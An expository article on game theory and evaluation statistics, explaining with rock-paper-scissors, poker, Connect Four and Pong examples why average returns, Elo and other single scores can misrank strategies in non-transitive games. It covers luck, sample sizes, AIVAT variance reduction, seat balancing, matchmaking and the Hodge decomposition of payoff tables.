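# Why game results and trajectory rewards do not rank strategies consistently in non-transitive games

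## Payoffs, strategies and the argument from returns

In a competitive game, what a player earns depends on the opponent as well as on the player. A poker player who wins steadily at one table may lose at another while playing the same way. In some games, called non-transitive, strategies also beat one another in a circle, as rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock. Both facts matter because people often infer that the strategy that earned more is the better one, for example when they read a chess rating list, a poker player's winnings or a leaderboard of AI systems. This inference is sometimes correct. Checking it requires a few terms from game theory, nearly all of which can be illustrated with rock-paper-scissors.

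### Strategies and expected payoffs

Rock-paper-scissors is a two-player zero-sum game. If a win scores +1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, the two players' scores add up to zero in every round.

A strategy is a complete rule for how to act in every situation of a game. One round of rock-paper-scissors has a single situation, so "always play rock" is a strategy. In longer games, the rule must cover many more situations. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020), a DeepMind study of games from tic-tac-toe to StarCraft, treats a strategy as a mapping from every state of the game to an action. A plan like "attack early" is too incomplete to count because it doesn't specify every move. A neural network with fixed weights is a strategy because it gives an action, or a set of probabilities over actions, for any position it receives. Further training turns it into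 a different strategy.

"Always play rock" is a pure strategy because it involves no randomness. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies, and its payoff is an expectation, the average of their payoffs weighted by those probabilities. *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (Nash, 1950) gives both definitions. Against rock, a player who chooses paper two-thirds of the time and scissors one-third wins two rounds in three and loses the third, for an average payoff of +1/3 per round.

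Real data are records of particular games. In *Learning Strategy Representation for Imitation Learning in Multi-Agent Games*, Lei, Lee and colleagues (2024), whose definitions are useful here, train programs to imitate the players in such records. A trajectory is the record of what one player saw and did in one game. The trajectory reward, or return, is the total reward that player received. In their 500-round version of rock-paper-scissors, the return is the number of rounds won minus the number lost.

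The expected payoff f(a, b) is the mean return of strategy a against strategy b over unlimited games. In a zero-sum game, f(b, a) = −f(a, b), and a strategy playing a copy of itself averages zero. If one seat has an advantage, as the first move does in many board games, the two strategies have to play each seat equally often. Czarnecki and colleagues have each pair play once from each side. Strategy a beats strategy b when f(a, b) is above zero, though b may still win many individual games.

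A payoff table lists the expected payoff for every pair of strategies in a set. The one below shows the payoff per round to the strategy on the left. "Paper-heavy" plays paper two-thirds of the time and scissors one-third, and "even" plays each option a third of the time.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Paper-heavy | Even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +1 | −1/3 | 0 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −1 | −1/3 | 0 |
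| Scissors | −1 | +1 | 0 | +2/3 | 0 |
| Paper-heavy | +1/3 | +1/3 | −2/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Even | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Over 500 rounds, the paper-heavy player should finish about 167 points ahead against rock and about 333 points behind against scissors. Individual returns will vary around these figures by chance.

A best response to a strategy is one that earns the most against it. Scissors is the best response to the paper-heavy mix, and paper is the best response to rock. In a two-player game, a Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, so neither player gains by switching alone. In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium has both players using the even mix, because an opponent can exploit any uneven one.

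Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and pure strategies has an equilibrium, provided the players may mix. In the two-player zero-sum case, all equilibria give the players the same expected payoffs. If the game is also symmetric, so that both players face identical options, the shared value has to be zero, and an equilibrium strategy then loses to nothing on average. (How much a strategy loses on average to its best response is its exploitability.)

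Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) write in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* that, loosely speaking, equilibria replace the notion of a best agent in games that have none. The equilibrium strategy in rock-paper-scissors, an even mix of the three moves, never loses on average, but it is not the best strategy against every opponent. It wins nothing on average against an opponent who always plays rock, while "always paper" wins a point a round.

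### Hold'em, Connect Four and Pong

Rock-paper-scissors is too small to cover everything that goes wrong with returns, so three larger games will carry most of the argument.

Heads-up Texas hold'em is two-player poker. Each player receives two private cards, and five shared cards are then dealt face up in three stages, with a round of betting before the first stage and after each one. Players can match a bet, raise it or fold, and folding surrenders the pot. If nobody folds, the best five-card hand wins the pot. The game has hidden information and a great deal of chance. The size of a win also varies from hand to hand, so a strategy can win most of its hands and still lose money if the pots it wins are small and the ones it loses are large.

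In limit hold'em, the rules fix the size of bets and cap the number of raises, while in no-limit hold'em a player may bet all their chips. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) lists the two-player (heads-up) limit game as essentially solved, because researchers have computed a strategy very close to equilibrium. The no-limit game remains unsolved, although programs play it at a superhuman level.

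Connect Four is a game without chance in which both players can see the whole position. They take turns dropping discs into an upright grid of seven columns and six rows, where each disc falls to the lowest free cell in its column. The first player to line up four of their discs in any direction wins, and the game is a draw if the board fills up before anyone does. James Allen solved the game in 1988, and Victor Allis published an independent solution 15 days later. Both showed that the first player can force a win.

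Böck (2025), in *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 ConnectFour on Consumer Grade Hardware*, produced a look-up table of the outcome under perfect play from every position that can arise. The table is 89.6 gigabytes and took 47 hours to compute on a single processor core. A search that uses the table confirms in about nine seconds that the first player wins by opening in the centre. If the second player delays the loss as long as possible, the first player wins with the 41st of the board's 42 discs.

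Two perfect Connect Four players therefore each win when they move first, so their expected payoff against each other is zero if each moves first equally often. They may still earn different payoffs against other opponents. Once the first player has opened in the centre, every reply loses against perfect play, so a second player who knows only that the position is lost has no reason to prefer one reply to another. A fallible opponent may well find some replies harder to handle than others. Böck adds a search for the move that delays defeat the longest, which is a sensible rule, but others are possible. So even in a solved game with perfect information, a perfect strategy's payoff can depend on its opponent.

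Two-player Pong is a video game in which each player slides a paddle up or down one side of the screen to return a ball. In the version that Lei and colleagues use, a player who misses the ball loses the game. Both players move simultaneously at every time step, so neither can wait to see what the other does. Each player observes the positions of the ball and paddles over two consecutive steps, from which it can work out where the ball is heading. The researchers score a pairing in Pong, and in Connect Four, as wins minus losses, divided by games played, so scores range from −1 to +1. For hold'em they use the average number of chips won or lost.

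### A return belongs to a pair of strategies

The expected payoff f(a, b) depends on both strategy a and the opposing strategy b, so "the reward of strategy a" is incomplete unless b is specified, just as "the distance to Paris" is incomplete without a starting point.

The habit of leaving out the opponent probably comes partly from single-player tasks, where it does no harm. *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Littman, 1994) describes the usual model for learning from reward, the Markov decision process, in which one adaptive agent acts in an environment whose responses follow fixed probabilities. Any other agents can only be part of that environment, so their behaviour is fixed too. Each strategy then has a single mean return, and strategies can be ranked by their returns, apart from ties. If one strategy for stacking blocks averages 10 points and another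 averages 8, the first is better at that task, as measured by the reward. The paper proposes Markov games as a wider model that allows several adaptive agents, and studies the case of two with opposed goals. In the small game it uses as a demonstration, the optimal policy is random. In a Markov decision process, some deterministic policy always does at least as well as any random one.

Fixing the opponent reduces the game to the single-player case. Balduzzi and colleagues build their mathematics on this step. With b fixed, f(·, b) is an ordinary objective that scores every strategy, but each opponent gives a different objective. Against rock, the three pure strategies rank, from best to worst, paper, rock, scissors. Against paper the order is scissors, paper, rock, and against scissors it is rock, scissors, paper. Each of these is a valid ranking, but no two put the same strategy first.

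A strategy's return can depend on the opponent even when the strategies rank in the same order against every opponent. Suppose Ann has a skill score of 5, Ben 4 and Cat 0, and each player's expected payoff is their own score minus their opponent's. Ann earns 1 against Ben and 5 against Cat, but she does better than Ben against every possible opponent, and the game has no cycles. Now suppose the record contains only games between Ann and Ben and games between Ben and Cat, and an analyst compares Ann's return with Ben's return from his games with Cat. Ann averages 1 and Ben averages 4, so the weaker player has the higher return. Opponent dependence can therefore make returns misleading even in a transitive game.

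This matters for anyone who learns from recorded play. *ELA* (Lei, Lee and colleagues, 2024), a closely related paper by the same group, argues that zero-sum games need a different approach from single-player data because outcomes depend so much on the opponent's strategy. In its recorded games of hold'em, a filter that kept only the better-rewarded trajectories would have thrown out many from expert players.

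### The four premises

Suppose strategy a has a higher mean return than strategy b in a record of games. Concluding that a is the better strategy requires four premises.

1. *The observed mean is close to the expected payoff.* This fails when there are too few games for luck to average out, as when a poker player has a good week.
2. *The strategies compared met comparable opponents, or someone has corrected for the difference.* This fails when one of them faced weaker opposition, like Ben, or sat more often in the favoured seat.
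3. *Results against the opponents met carry over to others through one number per strategy.* This fails when the advantage of a over b reverses against an opponent missing from the record, as paper's advantage over scissors against rock reverses once the opponent plays paper.
4. *There is one agreed quantity that "better" names.* This fails when one person means the highest average against the usual crowd, another means the smallest loss to the strongest opponent, and the two standards pick out different strategies.

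The leaderboard that Plomecka and colleagues maintain relies on all four. It covers 39 language models and 147,015 matches across ten games. The organisers schedule repeated matches to deal with luck, up to 200 per pair of models in poker and 40 in chess, and stop early once the order of a pair looks settled. When the seat can affect the result, they can replay a match with the models swapped and the same random seed. They then fit a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each player a single strength and predicts the chance of a win from the two players' strengths, so beating a strong model counts for more than beating a weak one.

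That fit assumes the third premise, and the paper lists as a limitation its assumption that one transitive strength can summarise performance across games. The leaderboard's definition of "better" gives all ten games equal weight. In its first release, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had almost the same rating, 247.0 and 243.3. Head to head, Opus 5 won at every board game except chess, while Sol won at bargaining and at poker, the latter by 118 matches to 82. The overall rating would therefore have been a poor guide for choosing a model to play poker.

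## Luck and the choice of opponents

A ranking by returns can be wrong even when the strategies have a perfect order, in which each one beats all those below it. A weaker strategy can rank above a stronger one by luck when the record is short, and it can stay there over a long record if its opponents are weak.

### How many games it takes

Suppose a strategy earns m per game on average against some fixed opponent, and its returns have a standard deviation of s. The mean of n independent games then has a standard error of s/√n, which is roughly how far it strays from m by chance. By the usual convention, an observed mean differs reliably from zero if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors away, because chance alone produces a gap that large only 5% of the time. Setting m equal to 1.96 s/√n and solving for n gives

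n = (1.96 s / m)²

A player who wins 55% of games, scored +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, averages 0.1 per game, and s is very close to 1. The formula gives 19.6², or about 384 games. After 384 games, the observed mean is as likely to fall below 0.1 as above it, so the player has an even chance of passing the test. An 80% chance takes about twice as many games. Because the formula squares m, smaller edges take far more games to detect, and a player who wins 51% needs about 9,600. Comparing two strategies' means takes twice as many games for each strategy as comparing one mean with zero, because both means are uncertain.

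The games also have to be independent. Goodman, Perez-Liebana and Lucas (2025) point out in *Seeding for Success*, a study of luck in tabletop games, that two programs without any randomness will play the same game of chess every time. The same is true of Connect Four, so one game from each seat would determine the expected payoff between two such programs, and further games would add no information.

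No-limit hold'em is at the other extreme, because the pots vary so much in size. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) reports a standard deviation of 25.962 chips per hand over a million hands between two copies of one program. The big blind, which is the larger of the two forced opening bets and the unit players use to count winnings, was 2 chips, so the standard deviation was about 13 big blinds. Edges are tiny by comparison. Poker players regard 10 big blinds per 100 hands as an immense win rate, according to *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026). Detecting an edge of that size would take about 65,000 hands according to the formula, and detecting half of it would take about 259,000.

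This limit affects real matches. In 2015, four leading professionals played 80,000 hands against a program called Claudico and won by 9.16 big blinds per 100 hands. *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em Competition* (Ganzfried, 2015) reports that the result was significant at the 90% level but not the 95% level. Ranking the humans by their returns is even harder. Dong Kim lost the least of the four professionals who later played the program Libratus, but *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (2020) calls a statistical comparison of the four impossible because the variance is so high.

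### Taking out the luck of the cards

One remedy is to play each deal twice with the cards swapped, which poker researchers call duplicate play. In Ganzfried's example, one human holds aces against the computer's kings and wins $5,000, while another human holds kings against the computer's aces in the same situation and loses $10,000. The first hand alone makes the human look like the better player, but the computer won more with the same cards. The Claudico match did this with pairs of humans in separate rooms, presumably because one person would recognise a repeated hand. Programs can play both sides themselves, provided they keep no memory of the first run.

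How much mirroring reduces the variance depends on how far the deal decides the result. Suppose two identical players play a deal that gives the first seat a probability p of winning. Each player wins one of the two mirrored games on average, and the variance per game is p(1 − p). If p is one half for every deal, the variance is 0.25, the same as without mirroring. If every deal fully determines the winner, p is always 0 or 1 and the variance is 0.

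Goodman and colleagues estimated these variances for eleven games. In their version of poker, mirroring cut the variance per game from 0.249 to 0.113, but in most of the other games it made little difference. Their poker players started with only five big blinds each, so a game often lasted a single hand and some shuffles were unwinnable. With deeper stacks, the two runs of a deal can diverge more. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (2016) reports that in no-limit hold'em, duplicate matches and a second technique together narrowed the confidence intervals by only about 20%, which means the same precision takes roughly a third fewer hands.

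When Goodman and colleagues made their programs stronger by giving them more thinking time, the shuffle or the dice had more influence on the result in nearly every game. A strong player is more likely than a weak one to turn a good hand into a win.

AIVAT, a method by Burch and colleagues, estimates the luck in each hand and subtracts it. It starts from a rough estimate of what each situation is worth to a player, such as the average result when a program plays itself from there. Each time a card is dealt, it compares the estimated value after that card with the average over all the cards that could have been dealt, and subtracts the difference from the player's winnings. If a pair of aces is estimated to be worth 5 big blinds and an average hand zero, a player who is dealt aces and wins 8 big blinds is credited with 3.

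These corrections introduce no bias, even when the value estimates are poor. The evaluator knows the exact probability of every card, so the difference between one card's estimated value and the probability-weighted average over all possible cards has a mean of zero. Poor estimates do remove less of the luck, and they can even add noise.

Good poker strategies randomise their bets, so luck comes from the betting as well as the cards. If the evaluator knows one player's strategy, AIVAT corrects for that player's random choices as it does for the cards. The opponent couldn't see the player's private cards and would have acted the same whatever they were, so AIVAT can also average over all the hands the player might have held, weighted by how likely the strategy was to play each of them that way. The standard deviations below come from the million hands of self-play, and the last column is calculated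 from them using the sample-size formula.

| Estimate | Standard deviation per hand (big blinds) | Hands needed for an edge of 5 big blinds per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips won | 13.0 | 259,000 |
| Corrected for the cards | 10.6 | 174,000 |
| Also averaged over the player's possible hands | 8.0 | 99,000 |
| AIVAT | 4.0 | 25,000 |

Both players were copies of the same program, so the true expected payoff was zero. After a million hands, one copy was still ahead by about 1.9 big blinds per 100 hands by raw chip count, while the AIVAT estimate was 0.1.

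The correction can reverse the sign of a result. Pluribus, a program for six-player hold'em, played 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time. Kim and Sandholm list its raw result as a loss of 7.0 big blinds per 100 hands with a standard error of 8.8, and its AIVAT result as a win of 4.8 with a standard error of 2.5. The win is 1.92 standard errors above zero, which is enough for the one-sided test customary in this work but just short of the 1.96 used above.

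AIVAT has two practical weaknesses. First, most of its reduction in standard error comes from knowing a player's strategy. Kim and Sandholm did not have Pluribus's strategy, and an established method that corrects for the cards alone lowered the standard error only from 8.8 to 8.5. Second, the evaluator must choose the value estimates before seeing the data. To show why, Kim and Sandholm tuned the estimates to the Pluribus hands and obtained overwhelming statistical "proof" both that each of the 14 players had won and that each had lost.

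Even a luck-adjusted score should be reported with an uncertainty interval. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026), which tests poker agents against a strong program, reports both raw winnings and a luck-adjusted score called AIVAT. *PokerSkill* (2026), a system that gives a language model written poker guidance, scored −6.1 ± 6.6 big blinds per 100 hands against that program. The interval just includes zero and also includes a loss of 12 big blinds per 100 hands, so the result is weak evidence that the two are equally good.

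### Seats

A seat advantage can look like luck in a single game, but it doesn't average out if the same player keeps the better seat. Dark Hex is a board game in which players cannot see each other's stones. In the Kaggle data that Plomecka and colleagues cite, the first mover won 61.6% of 2,424 games. At that rate, with a win scored as +1 and a loss as −1, a player who always moved first against an equally good opponent would average about +0.23 per game. Playing more games would make this false lead look more certain.

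Balancing the seats removes the seat's advantage, as long as both halves of each mirrored pair are played. Plomecka and colleagues' scheduler keeps a missing half in the queue even after the order of the two models looks settled. Burch and colleagues treat the seat assignment as a chance event, a coin flip before the hand, and correct for it as they do for the deal of a card.

### A misleading average in a perfect order

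A weaker player can have the higher average return, as Ben did, even when everyone has played everyone. Suppose luck and seats have averaged out, so every pairing yields exactly its expected payoff. Player A beats B by 0.2 per game, B beats C by 0.6, and A beats C by 0.8. A is the best of the three, and does better than B against any of them. But A plays B 90 times and C only 10 times, while B also plays C 810 times.

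A's average return is (90 × 0.2 + 10 × 0.8) / 100 = 0.26. B's is (90 × −0.2 + 810 × 0.6) / 900 = 0.52, twice as high. B did worse than A in their 90 games against each other but has the higher average return because 90% of B's games were against the weakest player. Playing ten times as many games on the same schedule would give the same two averages.

The fix is to calculate skill scores from the payoffs, like those of Ann, Ben and Cat. Only differences between scores matter, so we can set C's score to 0. The payoffs against C then give B a score of 0.6 and A a score of 0.8, which also match A's payoff against B, since 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. A payoff table is additive if the differences between such scores reproduce every entry. In an additive table, a player's average return is their own score minus the average score of the opponents they met, so adding the opponents' average recovers the player's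 score.

| | Games | Average return | Average score of opponents | Own score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| B | 900 | 0.52 | 0.08 | 0.60 |
| C | 820 | −0.60 | 0.60 | 0.00 |

Nobody knows the opponents' scores beforehand, so a fitting procedure has to estimate them all together. Here it would find the right scores however often each pair had played, because one set of scores fits every pairing exactly. A and C need not have played each other, since the difference between their scores follows from their results against B. The method does need a chain of games linking any two players, because if a group never plays the rest, their games can't show whether that group ranks above or below the rest.

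Additivity is a stronger condition than a perfect order. If A beat C by only 0.3, A would still be first and C last, but no scores would fit all three results exactly, and the fitted scores would depend partly on the schedule.

### Where unequal opponents come from

Lopsided schedules are common and sometimes deliberate. Online games usually match players of similar skill because close games are more enjoyable. *EOMM* (2017), a paper on matchmaking, describes the Bradley-Terry model, in which a player's chance of winning is their own skill divided by the sum of the two players' skills. Two equal players each win half the time, whether both are beginners or both are champions. As the matching improves, everyone's win rate moves towards one half, and win rates become less useful for telling who is good. *Ludometrics* (2018), a paper on measuring luck, accordingly includes the matchmaking rule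 in its definition of a player's distribution of outcomes.

Most of the information about skill then comes from who the opponents were, and the system chose them using its own earlier ratings. *Skill Issues* (Bober-Irizar, Dua and McGuinness, 2024) studies this circularity in the team shooter Counter-Strike: Global Offensive. It compares three rating systems while letting the ratings influence who plays whom next, because a fixed archive of past matches cannot show that effect.

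Evaluators who want to save money end up with a similar schedule. The number of games needed to rank two players rises steeply as the gap between them shrinks, so these evaluators schedule more games between close pairs. In Plomecka and colleagues' tournament, pairs of models within 40 rating points of each other used 95.6% of their allotted games, and pairs at least 500 points apart used 15.5%. This schedule cut the total number of games by about 60%, but a strong model's raw win rate then comes disproportionately from games against other strong models.

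The draw in a knockout tournament gives players opponents of unequal strength. If there are eight players and the better one always wins, the best player wins the tournament, but the second-best reaches the final only if the draw puts the two in opposite halves, which happens four times in seven. If they meet in the first round, the second-best player finishes with one loss and no wins, the same record as the worst. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a Kaggle platform for language models that also mirrors its poker hands, uses brackets for publicity but bases its analysis on a full round-robin.

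When a program learns by playing recent copies of itself, its opponent improves as it does, so its average return stays near zero whether or not it is getting better. Suppose that in a poker-like game with an additive table, each version beats the one before by 0.02 big blinds a hand. The fiftieth successor would beat the original by one big blind a hand, but no version would have averaged more than 0.02 in training. Measuring the progress requires playing new versions against old ones.

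More games reduce the error due to luck, and fitted scores correct for unequal opponents when the table is additive, but neither helps with a cycle. More rounds of rock-paper-scissors only make it clearer that the three moves form a cycle. If the three meet equally often, the best-fitting scores are all equal and predict a tie in every pairing, although one of the two moves always wins. If paper meets rock nine times as often as either meets scissors, a least-squares fit ranks paper first, scissors second and rock last, even though scissors always beats paper.

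## What non-transitivity is and what a single score leaves out

A cycle is a chain of strategies in which each beats the next and the last beats the first. Suppose a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. If a score s gave the winner of every pairing the higher number, then s(a) > s(b) > s(c) > s(a), and s(a) would be greater than itself. No such score can exist, whether it is an average return, a rating or prize money. The same argument applies to longer cycles.

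A set of strategies is transitive if, whenever a beats b and b beats c, a also beats c. If no two strategies tie, a set is transitive exactly when it has no cycle. Such a transitive set always has a score that reproduces who beats whom, as Vadori and Savani (2023) prove in *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating*. For a finite set, one such score is the number of other strategies that each strategy beats.

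Ties can make a set of strategies non-transitive even without a cycle. For example, strategy a may beat b, and b may beat c, while a and c tie. No single score fits these results, because a's score would have to be both higher than c's and equal to it.

Additivity is stricter because the scores must also give the margins. Papers use these terms inconsistently. For instance, Balduzzi and colleagues use "transitive" to mean additive in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*.

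### A cycle in three-card poker

Cycles can arise among sensible ways of playing a small poker game. The deck has a jack, a queen and a king. Each player antes one chip and receives one card. The first player either checks, and the higher card wins the two antes, or bets one more chip. After a bet, the second player either folds and loses the ante, or calls by adding a chip, and the higher card wins. This is a simplified version of Kuhn poker, a standard test game from 1950. *No-Regret Strategy Solving in Imperfect-Information Games via Pre-Trained Embedding* (2025) sets out the full rules, which also let the second player bet after a check.

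Most decisions are easy. A player with a king should bet when acting first and call when acting second. A player with a jack should fold to a bet, since a jack can't win a showdown. A player with a queen should check when acting first, because an opponent with a jack would fold to a bet and an opponent with a king would call. The two remaining choices are whether to bluff by betting with a jack and whether to call a bet with a queen, which together give four strategies.

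- N never bluffs and folds a queen.
- B bluffs and folds a queen.
- C never bluffs and calls with a queen.
- D bluffs and calls with a queen.

The six possible deals are equally likely. The table lists the first player's winnings in chips, which depend on whether the first player bluffs with a jack and whether the second player calls with a queen.

| First player's card | Second player's card | No bluff, queen folds | Bluff, queen folds | No bluff, queen calls | Bluff, queen calls |
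|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | Q | +1 | +1 | +2 | +2 |
| K | J | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Q | K | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Q | J | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| J | K | −1 | −2 | −1 | −2 |
| J | Q | −1 | +1 | −1 | −2 |
| **Average** | | **0** | **+1/6** | **+1/6** | **−1/6** |

A game here is one deal in each seat. When B plays N, B gains 1/6 in the first seat because its bluffs make N fold queens. In the second seat B breaks even, because N doesn't bluff and B folds queens. So B beats N by 1/6 per game.

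C beats B by 1/6. C breaks even in the first seat and wins 1/6 in the second by calling B's bluffs. But N beats C by the same amount. N bets only kings, so C loses an extra chip each time it calls with a queen.

D beats B by 1/3 because it steals pots from B and catches B's bluffs. D loses to C by 1/3 and ties with N. The table below shows all the payoffs and each strategy's row average.

| | N | B | C | D | Row average |
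|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | 0 | −1/6 | +1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| B | +1/6 | 0 | −1/6 | −1/3 | −1/12 |
| C | −1/6 | +1/6 | 0 | +1/3 | +1/12 |
| D | 0 | +1/3 | −1/3 | 0 | 0 |

C has the highest average but loses to N, which averages zero, while B has the lowest average but beats N. None of the four is a blunder, since each is the best of the four against one of the others. D beats B and B beats N, but D only ties with N, which illustrates the complication with ties.

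### Splitting a payoff table in two

Any payoff table is the sum of a part that scores explain and a part that they leave out. The mathematical name for this split is the Hodge decomposition, which Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) apply to the evaluation of AI systems in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*. To calculate it:

1. Give each strategy a score equal to the average of its row, counting the zero against itself.
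2. For each pair, subtract one score from the other. These differences form the score part.
3. Subtract the score part from the original table. What remains is the cyclic part.

Every row of the cyclic part averages zero, so a strategy's gains against some opponents cancel its losses against others. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026), a paper on training language models from human preferences, gives a short proof that the split is unique. Because the cyclic part must average zero in every row, it adds nothing to the row averages of the original table. Those averages therefore determine the scores, except for a constant that could be added to all of them.

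A table with three strategies and an adjustable number c makes the two parts visible.

| | A | B | C | Row average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.3 + c | 0.6 − c | 0.3 |
| B | −0.3 − c | 0 | 0.3 + c | 0 |
| C | −0.6 + c | −0.3 − c | 0 | −0.3 |

In the score part, A beats B by 0.3, B beats C by 0.3 and A beats C by 0.6. In the cyclic part, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by c. The c's cancel in every row, so the averages are 0.3, 0 and −0.3 whatever c is, even though different values of c produce quite different games.

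| c | A against B | B against C | A against C | Kind of table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.6 | Additive |
| 0.1 | +0.4 | +0.4 | +0.5 | Transitive, not additive |
| 0.5 | +0.8 | +0.8 | +0.1 | Transitive, not additive |
| 0.7 | +1.0 | +1.0 | −0.1 | Cycle |

If a win scores +1 and a loss −1, the last row describes a game in which A always beats B, B always beats C, and C beats A in 55% of their games. An analyst with only the averages from a balanced round-robin could not tell this game from the additive one at c = 0. In both, A appears clearly the best and C clearly the worst.

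Scores can leave out much more information as the number of strategies grows. A table of n strategies has n(n − 1)/2 pairings, but n scores provide only n − 1 independent differences. A leaderboard of 39 players has 741 pairings and 38 independent score differences, so specifying the cyclic part can take another 703 numbers. These may all be close to zero, but we can't tell from the scores.

Adding payoffs around a loop tests for additivity. In an additive table every such sum is zero, because each score is added once and subtracted once. Here the sum is f(A, B) + f(B, C) + f(C, A) = 3c. Conversely, if every loop of three sums to zero, the table is additive. Each strategy's score can be its payoff against any fixed strategy R, because f(a, b) = f(a, R) + f(R, b) = f(a, R) − f(b, R), which is the difference between the two scores.

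*The Network HHD* (Strang, Abbott and Thomas, 2020) uses the size of the cyclic part to measure intransitivity. This is a reasonable measure of how much the scores leave out, but it doesn't show whether a cycle exists. The squares of the payoffs in the three pairings add up to 0.54 + 3c², where 3c² comes from the cyclic part. At c = 0.5, the cyclic part accounts for 58% of the total, and the table is still transitive. At c = −0.35, it accounts for only 40%, yet B beats A, C beats B and A beats C.

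The split also depends on which strategies are in the table. With only N, B and C, all three poker scores are zero and the whole table is cyclic. Adding D raises C's score to 1/12 and lowers B's to −1/12, although no payoff among the first three changes. The cyclic part is now a loop of four in which N beats C, C beats D, D beats B and B beats N, each by 1/4.

### When scores misrank a transitive set

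A perfect order guarantees that a correct score exists, but not that averaging or a standard rating system will produce it. Elo ratings, which come from chess, are fitted scores whose differences predict the chance of winning. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) describes a family of three-player games in which Elo can rank the players incorrectly. Suppose player 1 wins 55% of games against each of the others, while player 2 wins 95% against player 3. Player 1 has the advantage over both opponents, but in a round-robin where each pair plays equally often, player 2 has the higher average win rate, 70% to player 1's 55%.

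Elo has the same flaw. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues show that the ratings settle where each player's predicted number of wins matches the actual number. When all players meet each other equally often, more wins therefore mean a higher rating, so player 2 ranks first.

The schedule can also change the ratings. If A and B each play only C in the table with c = 0.5, A earns 0.1 and B earns 0.8. Any fitted scores then put B first, although A beats B by 0.8 when they meet. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan, 2024) proves that each fixed schedule linking all the players leads to one final set of Elo ratings. It also proves that at least two schedules lead to different ratings unless the table is additive on the scale that Elo uses.

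The proof uses schedules in which only one chain of games connects any two players. The fitted difference between two players is then the sum of the results along that chain. A different schedule can connect them by a different chain, and the sums agree for every chain only if the results around each loop add up to zero.

Whether results add up depends on the scale used to measure them. Elo uses the logarithm of the odds of winning. Suppose A wins 75% of games against B, B wins 75% against C, and A wins 90% against C. The odds are 3 to 1, 3 to 1 and 9 to 1. Since 3 × 3 = 9, the logarithms add up and Elo fits perfectly. The payoffs, measured as win rate minus loss rate, are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8. These do not add up, so the same results have a small cyclic part on this scale. A cycle in who beats whom appears on both scales, because a payoff is positive exactly when the odds are better than even.

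### Strategies as points on a disc

A cyclic game can be drawn with two numbers per strategy instead of one. In the disc game of Balduzzi and colleagues, each strategy is a point in a disc, and the payoff of v = (v₁, v₂) against w = (w₁, w₂) is

f(v, w) = v₁w₂ − v₂w₁

The size of the payoff is twice the area of the triangle formed by the two points and the centre. Its sign depends on direction, so each strategy beats those less than half a turn anticlockwise from it and loses to those less than half a turn clockwise. Three points evenly spaced around the centre behave like rock, paper and scissors. If all three move twice as far out, their payoffs quadruple but the cycle stays the same. The strategy at the centre ties with every other strategy.

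The three-card poker game turns out to have this form. Let x be how often a player bluffs with a jack and y how often the same player calls with a queen. The first player's average winnings per deal are (x + y)/6 − xy/2, with x from the first player and y from the second. Measure both frequencies from one-third by setting u = x − 1/3 and v = y − 1/3. Over one deal in each seat, the payoff of a against b simplifies to

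f(a, b) = ½(v_a u_b − u_a v_b)

This is the formula for the disc game, apart from the factor of one-half and the direction of rotation. N, B, C and D are the corners of a square. The centre of rotation is the strategy that bluffs one time in three and calls one time in three, and its payoff is zero against every opponent. Plus Magazine gives the same two frequencies for a version of the game with an ace, king and queen. The first player still profits in that version because only they can check with the middle card, but alternating seats makes the game fair.

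Bertrand and colleagues prove that a cycle runs through all the strategies if the centre lies inside the polygon spanned by the points in the picture, and that the set is transitive if the centre lies outside it. The triangle N, B, C contains the centre, so those three strategies form a cycle.

Players who never bluff lie along one edge of the square, where the payoff formula reduces to the additive form (y_b − y_a)/6. Within this group, the less often a player calls with a queen, the better they do, so N ranks highest and C lowest. An analyst with unlimited data from this group would find that one score per player fits every result exactly. Adding a bluffer like B creates a cycle, because N beats C, C beats B, and B beats N. Balduzzi and colleagues make the same point using rock and paper, noting that a strategy that seems to be dominated may belong to a cycle whose other members nobody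 has observed yet.

Larger games usually need more than one disc. Bertrand and colleagues use a standard theorem that a table of n strategies is a sum of at most n/2 disc games. They add that at most one of these discs can be transitive.

### Opponent dependence without a cycle

A strategy's return can vary with the opponent even when there is no cycle, as Ann's did against Ben and Cat. Which strategy is the better choice can also depend on the opponent. In the table with c = 0.5, A beats both B and C, and B beats C, so there is no cycle. But B is a better choice than A against C, because B earns 0.8 and A earns 0.1.

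Strong stochastic transitivity rules out this kind of reversal. Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026) define it in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*. If x has at least an even chance of beating y, and y has at least an even chance of beating z, then x's chance of beating z must be at least as high as the higher of those two chances. The better of two strategies therefore does at least as well as the other against every opponent. The three-strategy table meets this condition from c = 0 up to c = 0.15. From there until c reaches 0.6, A still beats both other strategies, but B does better than A against C.

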